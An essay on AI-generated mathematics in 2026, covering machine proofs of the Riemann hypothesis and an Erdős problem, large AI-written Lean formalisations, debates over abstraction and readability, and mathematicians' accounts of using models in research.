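One of the most admired machine proofs, GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 1196, is short enough to explain here. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form such a set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. Give each number *a* the weight 1/(*a* log *a*), using natural logarithms. Erdős proved in 1935 that the total weight of a primitive set can't exceed a fixed bound. In his doctorate Jared Lichtman proved that the primes have the largest total, about 1.64. In the spring GPT-5.4 Pro proved that the total is at most slightly more than 1 when every number in the set is large.

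The proof uses a random walk that starts at a large number and multiplies by a prime power at every step. Each number it visits divides all the later ones, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set. If the chance of visiting any given large number *a* is 1/(*a* log *a*), the total weight of the set is the chance of visiting one of its members, which is at most 1.

It remains to find a walk with these chances. Let Λ(*q*) be log *p* when *q* is a power of the prime *p*. From *n*, the walk moves to *nq* with probability

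log *n* × Λ(*q*) / (*q* (log *nq*)²).

The walk can reach *m* only from *m*/*q*, where *q* is a prime power dividing *m*. If the walk has the desired chance of visiting *m*/*q*, that route contributes Λ(*q*)/(*m* (log *m*)²) to its chance of visiting *m*. The values of Λ(*q*) for the prime powers dividing *m* add up to log *m*. For 12, the prime powers are 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The contributions therefore add up to 1/(*m* log *m*), the desired chance of visiting *m*. The probabilities of all the moves from *n* add up to about 1, with an error that vanishes as *n* grows, so the theorem needs large numbers.

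The function Λ is more than a century old and is standard in courses on prime numbers, and random walks are just as familiar. Lichtman, who had worked on the original conjecture for four years, said the proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. A reader can see why the theorem is true and can try the same walk on other questions about divisibility. The proof is therefore a counterexample to the claim that models can produce only brute-force proofs, although its idea is small compared with the year's biggest results.

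An AI-generated proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is more typical. The conjecture says that if a network can't be cut in two by removing a single connection, then it has a collection of loops such that every connection lies in exactly two of them. For the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection. Scientific American reported that the proof required "surprisingly little in the way of new ideas" and combined methods that people had tried before. Gowers's explanation implies that models should be able to prove general theorems of this kind.

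### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the vertical line where the real part of the variable is 1/2. If it is true, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is at most roughly √*x* times a logarithmic factor. When *x* is a trillion, for example, √*x* is a million, and the estimate differs from the true count of 37,607,912,018 by 38,263.

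The first major AI result in this area came in August, when a research version of Claude helped prove that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning that no two coincide. In 1989 Brian Conrey had shown that more than two fifths lie on the line, and later work had raised that proportion only slightly. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Other mathematicians took up the work, and *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Youness Lamzouri from September and a preprint from October that raised the proportion to 67.35%.

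On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe the primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. He released the proof as Lean code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking the code in full.

The strategy comes from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for an analogous problem about curves over finite number systems. To bound the number of points *N* on a curve, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero to a high order *m* at every point, as *x*³ is zero to order 3 at *x* = 0. A function of degree *d* can have at most *d* zeros, counting each as many times as its order, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. A higher order gives a better bound. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of the order, and people had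 long looked for a substitute.

The new proof gets its substitute from theta lifts, operations dating from the second half of the twentieth century that turn a highly symmetric function into another with a different symmetry. Alpöge steered the work towards chaining them together, and Claude suggested a chain of about √*x* lifts for a sum over primes up to *x*. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out how the chain gives the bound. The proof builds a determinant from the lifts and estimates its size from above and from below. Leaving out some small corrections, the two estimates, per dimension, combine to give

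*A* − 3*L* − 2*I* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L*.

Here *R* is a scaled prime sum, *m* is the length of the chain, *A* is a very large main term, and *L* and *I* are error terms. The main terms cancel, which leaves *mR* ≤ 4*L* + 2*I*. Each lift counts the prime sum once more, so dividing by *m* shrinks the bound by a factor of about √*x*, as the Riemann hypothesis predicts. The bound limits *R* only from above, which is enough because a zero to the right of the critical line would repeatedly push the prime sum above the bound. A classical symmetry of the zeta function then excludes zeros to the left.

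The upper estimate comes mostly from the theory of symmetric functions on large groups, and the lower one from arithmetic, including the representations of Galois groups that Wiles also used for Fermat's Last Theorem. Liu's version is nearly 700 pages long and uses only published theorems and results it proves from them. The new parts are the determinant and the decision to make the chain so long.

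In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador mapped the proof onto 35 fields of mathematics. The proof's steps fell into 12 of them, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields, more than in any of the four other proofs he examined. He wrote that, as far as mathematicians could yet tell, the proof had needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician, and software sorted the steps automatically from a Lean proof whose creator expected most of it to be unnecessary. The breadth is still plausible, and a proof that broad is better suited to a system that knows every field than to a person.

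Zador also recalls Terence Tao's forecast in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The proof looks much more like a new connection. In October, Tao had still thought further progress might come around 2050.

Mathematicians began to reuse the method almost at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted a far shorter version. Four days later two independent preprints extended the result to some Dedekind zeta functions, which are the counterparts of the zeta function in other number systems. Liu, who wrote one of them, says that both follow the same strategy but carry it out in substantially different ways. The other, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), describes the method as one determinant with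 an upper and a lower bound whose main terms agree. That description is short enough for other people to pick up the idea, unlike a list of 17 million lines of code.

The proof has introduced a method that others now use, but it is less clear that it has introduced a concept. Theta lifts and determinants already existed, and no new definition from the proof has yet entered common use in the field. All the follow-up work so far concerns zeros of functions like zeta, and AI helped with much of it. Liu credits models with help in drafting, checking and reasoning, and Axiom Math has formalised its argument in Lean. It is therefore hard to tell how far people have absorbed the idea.

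Other efforts show how much remains to be understood. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical language but does not fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive the crucial arithmetic bound. In the week after the announcement, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Liu's complete account has since appeared, so readers who know the fields involved can now look for the reason in a text rather than in code.

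### Has AI built a new framework?

In August, Rafi and Schneier argued that AI results were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, and that no AI had solved a problem by developing an extensive new theory or conceptual framework. They accepted that choosing a direction and noticing an unexpected connection are creative acts. They also expected AI to develop such theories, and guessed that it would do so sooner rather than later.

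They called the results up to then relatively low-hanging fruit for AI, but that description does not suit the Riemann proof. The proof is an enormous construction whose parts have to fit together exactly, and it is clearly not a lucky hit in a search for examples. Maynard's remark about the August result on zeros also suggests that a machine had contributed a real idea by the time they wrote, or very soon afterwards.

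Their claim about frameworks has held up better. They describe building theory as finding the objects central to a question and then developing a theory that explains them. The Riemann proof uses known objects in a new way. Aggarwal and colleagues, who surveyed recent results in November, likewise found no AI-made concept as clear and significant as the concept of a group. But most theorems that people prove don't produce a new framework either, so judging whether machines are unusually bad at this requires knowing how often human solutions of comparable problems produce one. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did, while the cap-set bound arguably produced a new technique instead.

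De Toffoli and Duede (2026) set a higher standard in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. By that definition Alpöge's Lean release was not a proof when it appeared in November, but rewriting the argument could make it one. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that mathematics may have had its "Move 37", the 2016 AlphaGo move that baffled expert commentators and later changed how people thought about Go. The comparison is apt because the move became influential through players who studied it afterwards.

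### The cap-set test

To pass Gowers's cap-set test, a proof has to go far beyond earlier results, surprise him as much as the 2016 solution did, and lead to a similar burst of further work. He added that it should seem natural and beautiful in hindsight and be hard to find by accident.

The 2016 bound on sets with no three points in a line is a high standard to meet. In a grid with 1,000 dimensions, three points wide in each, older methods could show only that such a set contains at most roughly a thousandth of the grid. The 2016 bound is less than one part in 10³⁶. The proof is a few pages long, and within two months other mathematicians had used its method to study sunflowers, which are families of sets that overlap in a regular way, and to prove limits on a popular approach to fast matrix multiplication.

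GPT-5.4 Pro's random-walk argument is short and seems natural in hindsight, but it only sharpened a bound in a narrow area of number theory. The August theorem on zeros was a larger result. The proportion of zeta zeros known to be simple and on the critical line had been stuck near two fifths, and the theorem raised it to two thirds. Others found new proofs and improvements within two months. By late November, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had superseded part of the theorem by showing that all the zeros lie on the line, but mathematicians still don't know whether they are all simple.

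The Riemann proof clearly meets the requirement that the old results be eclipsed. In October, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner 2026), with proofs generated by an AI system, gave the best result of this kind for zeta functions in general, but it excluded zeros only to the right of 1 − 1/6000. Six weeks later, the Riemann proof excluded them to the right of 1/2 for the original zeta function. The method also surprised specialists, and a random search would be unlikely to find a chain of √*x* theta lifts. Most number theorists have not yet followed the argument, so they can't say whether it is natural in hindsight, and nobody has applied the determinant to a question that isn't about zeros. The cap-set method spread to other subjects within weeks, but its proof was short enough to read in an afternoon, and the Riemann proof was only fifteen days old on 5 December.

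## What machine-written formal libraries show about abstraction

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as Lean code, and models have written several other very large formal proofs this year. This code is a good place to look for theory building because whoever writes a formal library has to choose definitions that later files can use, state each lemma in a form that suits more than one proof, and decide what to leave out. If these choices are poor, later authors have to work around them or prove the same thing again.

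In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives an example of how much definitions matter. The main theorem of his preprint on an obscure branch of algebra was easy to state and prove once the right definitions were in place. The definitions stayed in use longer than the theorem. A 700-page book adopted their language, and Bessis used one of them to settle a classical conjecture.

### One lemma in two forms

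The product of two squares is a square. For example, 4 × 9 = 36, which is 6 × 6. Here are two ways to state this fact in Lean, without the proofs:

```lean
-- for the whole numbers only
theorem square_mul_nat (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ r, a = r * r) (hb : ∃ s, b = s * s) :
    ∃ t, a * b = t * t

-- for any commutative multiplication
theorem IsSquare.mul {G : Type*} [CommSemigroup G] {a b : G}
    (ha : IsSquare a) (hb : IsSquare b) : IsSquare (a * b)
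```

The proof is the same for both lemmas, because (*r* × *r*) × (*s* × *s*) = (*r* × *s*) × (*r* × *s*). But the first lemma applies only to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, while the second applies to anything with an associative and commutative multiplication, including fractions, polynomials and remainders after division by 12. A library that has only the first needs a separate lemma for each of these.

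The second lemma, which is the one in Mathlib, also has the right level of generality. Its statement fails for matrices, whose multiplication is not commutative. Let diag(a, b) be the 2×2 matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then diag(−1, −1) is the square of a quarter turn, and diag(1, 4) is the square of diag(1, 2), but their product, diag(−1, −4), is not the square of any real 2×2 matrix.

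Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form *r* + *r*, where most people would write 2 × *r*. The definition of "even" is then the definition of "square" with addition in place of multiplication, so Lean can also turn the lemma about squares into the lemma that the sum of two even numbers is even, without a separate proof. Somebody proving a single theorem would have no reason to care whether the definition used *r* + *r* or 2 × *r*.

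Bessis quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who calls this kind of work "canonization". It turns a one-off formalisation into library mathematics that is "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest", often changing the definitions and sometimes the theorem itself. Kontorovich calls it extremely difficult and slow.

Mathematicians have long disagreed about how much generality is good. In 1888 Richard Dedekind described the whole numbers by axioms and showed that any two systems satisfying them have the same structure, so it doesn't matter what numbers are. Avigad (2026) recounts in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that in 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel was still complaining that a textbook in the abstract style had made his own results unintelligible. Siegel feared that "senseless abstraction" would destroy mathematics by the end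 of the century. So a definition that serves a library well can still put off some of the people who know the subject best.

### Sphere packing

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved how densely equal balls can fill eight-dimensional space, and she and others soon did the same for dimension 24. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska started a project in 2024 to formalise the eight-dimensional proof. Volunteers wrote a blueprint, which breaks the proof into small statements, and began translating it into Lean.

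They also accepted help from companies. According to the Lean community's account, the start-up Math, Inc. used its system, Gauss, to fill 30 gaps, including a version of a contour integral that the volunteers had been struggling with for months. The company sent in some of these results, went silent for over two months, and then produced the complete proof in February 2026. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that Gauss finished dimension 8 in five days and dimension 24 in two weeks. A Math, Inc. researcher told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only the published paper for dimension 24.

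Math, Inc. (2026) reports that the code reached 500,000 lines at its peak, and that Gauss itself cut this to about 200,000 before release. *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026), a set of slides from April, gives 200,000 lines for the eight-dimensional proof alone, since reduced to 50,000. Accounts of the 24-dimensional proof range from 120,000 lines to more than 200,000, so all these figures are rough. By Loeffler's figures, three quarters of the lines in the original eight-dimensional proof were unnecessary. He describes the quality of the code as "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

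Gauss also proved something more general than the sphere-packing theorem required. Viazovska's proof uses modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions that come in levels. Gauss proved that at every level, a finite list of these functions generates all the others of the same kind. In the chat archive of the Lean community (2026), Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, calls this a neat result that "we eventually want in mathlib", but explains that the volunteers had left such results in the blueprint as corollaries. So people had decided that the general statement was worth having, and Gauss supplied the proof.

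Despite this, many people who work on formal mathematics were angry. Bessis gives two reasons. The proof had no interface, meaning clear definitions and short lemmas that would let others use parts of it without reading the whole, so merging it into Mathlib made no sense. And Math, Inc. had taken the credit for the first formalisation, which left little reward for anyone who cleaned it up. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalisation, warned that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and that nobody would get the understanding formalisation was supposed to bring. Hariharan told Scientific American that part of the project had been meant for a student's undergraduate thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. conceded that the company had not fully considered the consequences, and it now works with Hariharan and other experts.

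Only the first reason is evidence about abstraction, because the second is about credit and would apply even to a perfectly written proof. Bessis wrote in the spring that frontier models' ability to canonize a proof was barely above zero. The cut to 50,000 lines doesn't refute him, since removing redundant code is easier than finding better definitions.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

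The result is about 13 million lines long (10.5 million without generated boilerplate), more than five times the size of Mathlib. It contains 29,511 theorems that the agents shared with one another and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, or about 18 per shared theorem. Each lemma is local to one proof file, so other proofs could not use it. Many are probably too specialised to be useful elsewhere, but counting those proved more than once would show how much abstraction the agents missed.

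The shared theorems made the project possible. In earlier attempts, agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform built by a Columbia University group, DAPLab (2026), that describes it as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Every statement had a description in ordinary language, so an agent could search for a result before trying to prove it. Anthropic credits this with making the proof simpler. People designed the system for reuse, but the agents wrote the statements and checked one another's.

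The archive contains a good deal of theory. Buzzard, who was leading a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, notes in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that the archive develops Fontaine theory, a set of tools for studying symmetries of number systems, and part of Barry Mazur's work on elliptic curves. He told Anthropic that the proof is "multi-layered" and that machine-written formalisations are now "robust enough to be built upon". If the definitions in the lower layers had been badly wrong, the layers above would probably have failed.

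But the agents proved the deep theorems, including those of Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs. On the fourth day, Claude checked a lemma about a broad class of elliptic curves, which another agent had expected to take a few days. Claude found that the proof would need Ribet's theorem, which the project had rated as months of work, and that there was a shortcut only for the curve in Fermat's problem. Knowing where a general proof takes much more work is a useful kind of judgement, but it also leads to results like the lemma for whole numbers, and anyone who needs Ribet's theorem for another purpose would have to extend the code. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept".

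Human mathematicians do the same when they want to prove one particular theorem. Wiles proved only as much of the conjecture linking elliptic curves to modular forms as he needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, and others completed it several years later. The archive is therefore weak evidence that Claude can't generalise, because nobody asked it to. A fairer test would be to ask it to restate Ribet's theorem for Mathlib and have reviewers judge the result.

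One episode suggests that the agents could finish a difficult step without any of them clearly understanding the whole. Mazur published two well-known arguments, in 1977 and 1978, that could be used to prove a crucial fact about Fermat's curve. About five hours after the agents had proved this fact, a human reviewer's remark led Claude to read back through the finished statements and work out that the agents had followed the 1977 argument.

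### Definitions that nobody has checked

The headline figures for the three big formalisations don't count definitions, which is where theory building would show. Buzzard gives a figure that does, for the AI-written Lean library Tau Ceti, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The company Axiom used the library to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, the list of all the building blocks of finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of the library. About 5,600 of them, or 2%, are crucial for understanding the statement, because they contain definitions such as those of the sporadic groups, the 26 building blocks that fit no general pattern. Mathlib still lacks most of these definitions.

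Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right. If the code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably have omitted a simple group, and the theorem would have been false. The proof is a good check against definitions that leave something out but a poor one against definitions that let in too much, because a list with a superfluous entry still covers every simple group. Checking that a definition is correct also doesn't show whether it is convenient to use, which Mathlib's reviewers care about too.

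A formal proof can also be narrower than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard estimates that about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did so in every case. One paper proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper.

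### What length shows

The Riemann archive is the largest of the three formalisations, at 17 million lines. Bessis had imagined a laboratory proving the hypothesis with a two-million-line Lean proof, but did not expect exactly that to happen. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge estimated a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. Ten days after the release, Pagel wrote that nobody had read the code and that it almost certainly contained new connections between branches of mathematics, though no one knew where.

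Pagel calls this the "extraction problem". Part of the difficulty is that new and old results look alike in a formal archive. A step that surprised every specialist and a standard fact missing from Mathlib both appear as theorems with proofs. Liu's written account of the Riemann proof is far shorter than the archive, partly because it can cite published theorems that the archive has to prove.

A long archive is evidence about exposition and gaps in the library, but not about whether the idea behind the proof was good. Lean requires every step, however trivial, and Mathlib covers only part of the mathematics that research relies on. Generated boilerplate makes up about a fifth of the Fermat archive, and around 7% of the remaining lines come from failed attempts. The archive is 13 million lines long and Wiles's proof of the same theorem is 129 pages, but nobody takes the archive's length as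 a sign that his ideas were poor.

Length is more informative after refactoring has removed the waste. The sphere-packing proof shows that a first draft can be four times too long. Refactoring can also mean finding lemmas that several proofs share, and in 2024 researchers trained a neural network called REFACTOR to do this. They expanded the lemmas inside proofs from Metamath's library and trained the network to recover those lemmas. On proofs it had not seen, it found 19.6% of the theorems that people had used. It also extracted 16 new theorems from the library, and the refactored proofs used each of them 733.5 times on average.

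That is real reuse, but frequent use measures convenience, so a lemma that saves one dull step in hundreds of proofs would score well. The network also looked for repeated patterns in proofs that people had already organised, which is a different task from finding a definition that would reorganise them, as homology reorganised the study of shapes.

### Karagila's objection

The set theorist Asaf Karagila looked briefly at one of OpenAI's October papers and declined to read it through. The paper concerns the Partition Principle, which holds that dividing a set into parts never gives more parts than the set has members. The obvious proof picks one member from each part, and for infinite sets this requires the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many such picks at once. Mathematicians had wondered for over a century whether the principle also implies the axiom, and OpenAI's result is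 that it does not.

This is Karagila's speciality, and he had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) calls the paper "unclear, muddled" and strangely structured. He says its terminology is slightly off and its references include unpublished lecture notes. He can normally skim a paper on the axiom of choice and see its strategy, but he could not do so here. He did not look at the Lean code because it was enormous and he knows little about using Lean. He argues that authors have a duty to make their work accessible, and that releasing hundreds of such papers amounts to a denial-of-service attack on mathematicians' time.

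Karagila writes in *Blog posts from 2026* that some readers thought his refusal to read the code was reason enough to disregard everything else he had written. They have a point if the question is whether the theorem is true, because a checked proof of the right statement settles that, and reading millions of lines would add little. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing balls in three dimensions, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he values mathematics above all for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability". By that standard, the Lean code is the best part of OpenAI's release.

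Karagila's complaint is mainly that he can't learn anything from the paper, and checking doesn't answer that. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, believes results that Lean has verified. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he calls this basically an appeal to authority, and he doesn't consider himself to know a result until he has studied its proof. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton go further than Friedman and regard machine proofs that haven't been through this process as "dead logical artifacts".

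Reading the Lean code might not reveal the paper's argument either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a system told to produce a proof Lean accepts can change the argument. They show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a reader has to study the written argument to learn why that argument works.

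The best reply to Karagila is that a checked proof is a safe starting point for a better one, because the theorem stays proved while people simplify it. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a prediction that people will eventually produce readable, enlightening versions of OpenAI's papers, though this will take time. Models can help too. The same post quotes a writer who reports that someone else got a better-written version of one of the papers by asking Claude, and who asks why OpenAI had not done so.

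An older project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, shows what can come of working through a proof in this way. In 2020 Peter Scholze, unsure of one of his own theorems, challenged the Lean community to check it, and Johan Commelin and many others finished doing so in July 2022. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the project as an example of formalisation done for correctness. It also improved the mathematics, because Commelin found a simpler substitute for one of the proof's most difficult ingredients. But people did that work by hand and had to understand each step to write it down, an experience nobody gets when a model formalises a proof overnight.

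Whether anyone will simplify a proof depends on the result. The Riemann proof soon had a shorter version and a complete written account. The Partition Principle is a less famous problem with fewer specialists, and one of the best qualified has refused. In November Karagila wrote that most of the mathematicians he had talked to were in no hurry to read OpenAI's papers and were still debating whether they needed to.

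## What mathematicians report from working with models

Karagila was judging a finished paper. Mathematicians who use models on their own problems also see what a paper leaves out, such as how many attempts failed and who thought of the question. They often know their subject well enough to recognise a new idea. But they report from memory, they chose whether to write anything, and most have a stake in the answer.

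### Gowers and the sumset problems

In spring 2026 Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every sum of two of its members, including a member added to itself. The sumset of {0, 1, 2} is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, which has five members. The sumset of {0, 1, 3} has six, the most possible for a set of three numbers. A set whose sumset is as large as possible for its number of members is a Sidon set. Sets of *k* numbers can have sumsets of every size from 2*k* − 1 up to the maximum. Nathanson had proved that numbers up to 2^*k* − 1 are enough to achieve all these sizes, and asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

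Gowers reports in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that the model took 17 minutes to reduce the bound to a multiple of *k*², which is the best possible apart from the constant. Nathanson's proof had in effect used the powers of two, a Sidon set whose members grow very fast, and the model replaced them with a more compact Sidon set of a well-known kind. The first 20 powers of two run up to 524,288, while the most compact Sidon set with 20 members fits between 0 and 283. Gowers suspected that Nathanson had missed the improvement because his proof was by induction, and the idea becomes obvious only when someone restates the proof in terms of Sidon sets. He couldn't tell whether the model had restated the proof this way.

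The harder question was about sums of *h* numbers, for any fixed *h*. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already built sets with every possible number of sums when *k* is large, but their members grew exponentially with *k*. Some of his building blocks were sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. For example, there are 210 ways to choose four members of {0, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1024} to add together, with repeats allowed. Two choices give the same sum only in cases like 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, where one number is four times another. The set has five such pairs, and each removes one sum, leaving 205 different sums.

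Rajagopal wanted sets that lose sums in this controlled way but have much smaller members, and he had no idea whether any existed. ChatGPT kept the pairs but broke up the series. It took numbers *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on whose short sums never coincide, and included four times each number in the set as well. The set {0, *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, 4*u*₁, 4*u*₂, 4*u*₃} also has seven members, but with three pairs and 207 sums. Since no pair starts where another ends, the numbers don't have to grow exponentially as the set gets larger.

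In a guest section of Gowers's post, Rajagopal called the idea "completely original" as far as he could tell, and wrote that he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. The model found and proved it in less than an hour. Gowers thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis in combinatorics, though not an amazing one, because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's work.

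Gowers says that he contributed no mathematics himself, but Rajagopal had built the framework and, through Gowers, asked ChatGPT the question about smaller sets. The model then invented an object to meet Rajagopal's specification. This fits Gangloff's view that models do well when someone has already decided what kind of thing to look for. But it was more than a routine search, because Rajagopal, an expert, could not find such an object himself.

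By August, Gowers was using ChatGPT 5.6 Pro on open problems, with less success. Its answers often ended with the claim that it had not answered his question but had reduced it to a much narrower and more precise one. This sounded very promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. The model that forecast which geometric conjectures it could settle was similarly overconfident after reducing a problem. The later model was probably no worse than the earlier one, but Rajagopal's framework had already identified the missing piece of the sumset problem. On an open problem, nobody knows which reduction leaves an easier question.

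### Litt's surface of lines

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had a similar experience in geometry. His April 2026 slides, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, describe joint work with Krämer and Maculan on cubic threefolds, three-dimensional shapes defined by an equation of degree three. Each contains infinitely many straight lines, which form a two-dimensional family, so one can treat each line as a point on a surface.

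The three mathematicians were studying a linear map connected with this surface, and in particular its rank, the number of dimensions that its outputs fill. The outputs lie in a 51-dimensional space. The mathematicians had proved that the rank was 50 or 51, which was enough for their paper, but the exact value was a natural question.

Showing that the rank is at least 50 takes a calculation with one example. According to Litt, in April no model could do it correctly without help, though ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could with some guidance. The models couldn't show that the rank is not 51, and neither could the mathematicians in an hour or two of trying.

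The missing dimension corresponds to an object that is zero along a curve on the surface of lines. The mathematicians then calculated some examples, and the curve seemed to be one that geometers already knew, made up of the "lines of the second type". A line is of the second type if some plane touches the threefold along the line's whole length. The mathematicians stated this as a conjecture and asked Google's Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove it. Deep Think gave an essentially correct proof that combined several rather obscure facts about cubic threefolds. The proof shows that the rank is 50 and which dimension is missing.

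The case comes close to a controlled comparison, because the models failed when Litt asked for the number and Deep Think succeeded when he asked about the explanation. He writes that finding the right geometric explanation took the human authors substantial work and that existing tools seemed unable to find it. He also warns that many similar attempts to improve the paper failed, producing dozens of pages of incorrect arguments that were "difficult and unpleasant to sort through".

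Models have also improved Litt's proofs. In December 2025 he gave GPT-5.2 a draft paper that only sketched the proofs of two lemmas, and raced it to complete them. He finished first, but both of the model's proofs were essentially correct. He preferred its handling of one step to his own and used it in the paper. Kolda similarly preferred a machine's answer to her First Proof question.

### Daily use

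In August 2025 and again a year later, Aaron Pixton, an algebraic geometer at the University of Michigan, wrote notes on how useful he found language models. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) says 2026 is probably the year when some of his interactions with them became a net benefit to his understanding. He thinks they speed up his research by at most about 15%, because the main bottleneck is still his own understanding, which depends mostly on how long he has spent thinking.

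He finds models good at checking whether he has missed something simple, but poor at explaining. They haven't been particularly useful for solving his own research problems, many of which involve finding "a good formula" or "a nice description" of something. Models seem to have trouble with these, as one would expect if training rewards answers that a program can check, because a program can't easily check whether a formula is good.

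Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested. The proof had four main steps. The first contained a small point he hadn't noticed, and each of the others relied on a believable lemma with a sketchy or incorrect justification. He spent a few days trying to repair the lemmas, then replaced them with a better argument of his own. He now reads the first paragraph or so of a model's attempt mainly for a new perspective on the problem.

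Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses models to look for references, write code, suggest approaches and attempt proofs. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving each promising argument to two or three other models and asking what is wrong with it, then reading it critically himself. The models' objections save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent.

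For example, suppose each of three models overlooks a certain kind of mistake 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 2.7% of cases. If all three tend to accept the same plausible false steps, they could miss it together in 30%. Idrissi worries most about this kind of mistake, such as an extra hypothesis that slips in among a lot of sensible mathematics.

He has seen little evidence, in his own use of models, of sustained theory building or of the ability to decide which results should organise a paper. He cares most about these parts of mathematics. Because he values creating concepts and explaining why something is true above solving recognised open problems, he may look harder for these abilities than other users do and set a higher standard for them.

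### What several witnesses noticed

The most consistent complaint is that models don't show which part of an argument matters. Idrissi says they dwell on easy steps and mention the main idea only in passing. Pixton finds their explanations either bloated with unimportant details or so condensed that they are wrong or meaningless. Panidapu reports in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that Terence Tao told a Stanford symposium in May that a deep inequality can take up as much space in a machine proof as an obvious simplification. Idrissi, Pixton and Tao work in different fields, and First Proof's referees made the same criticism.

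Some mathematicians disagree. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker (2026) calls AI "an amazing writing tool" and has used it to prove and formalise new theorems. But he also uses it to proofread his own drafts, where he already knows the main point. Litt similarly considers models decent editors but is wary of letting them write.

Several mathematicians also describe long arguments that look convincing but fail at the hardest step, such as Pixton's three lemmas and Litt's dozens of pages. Gowers's reductions are a milder case because the model's output made clear that the argument was unfinished. These reports are more informative than general impressions because each comes from someone who tried to use the argument and found where it failed.

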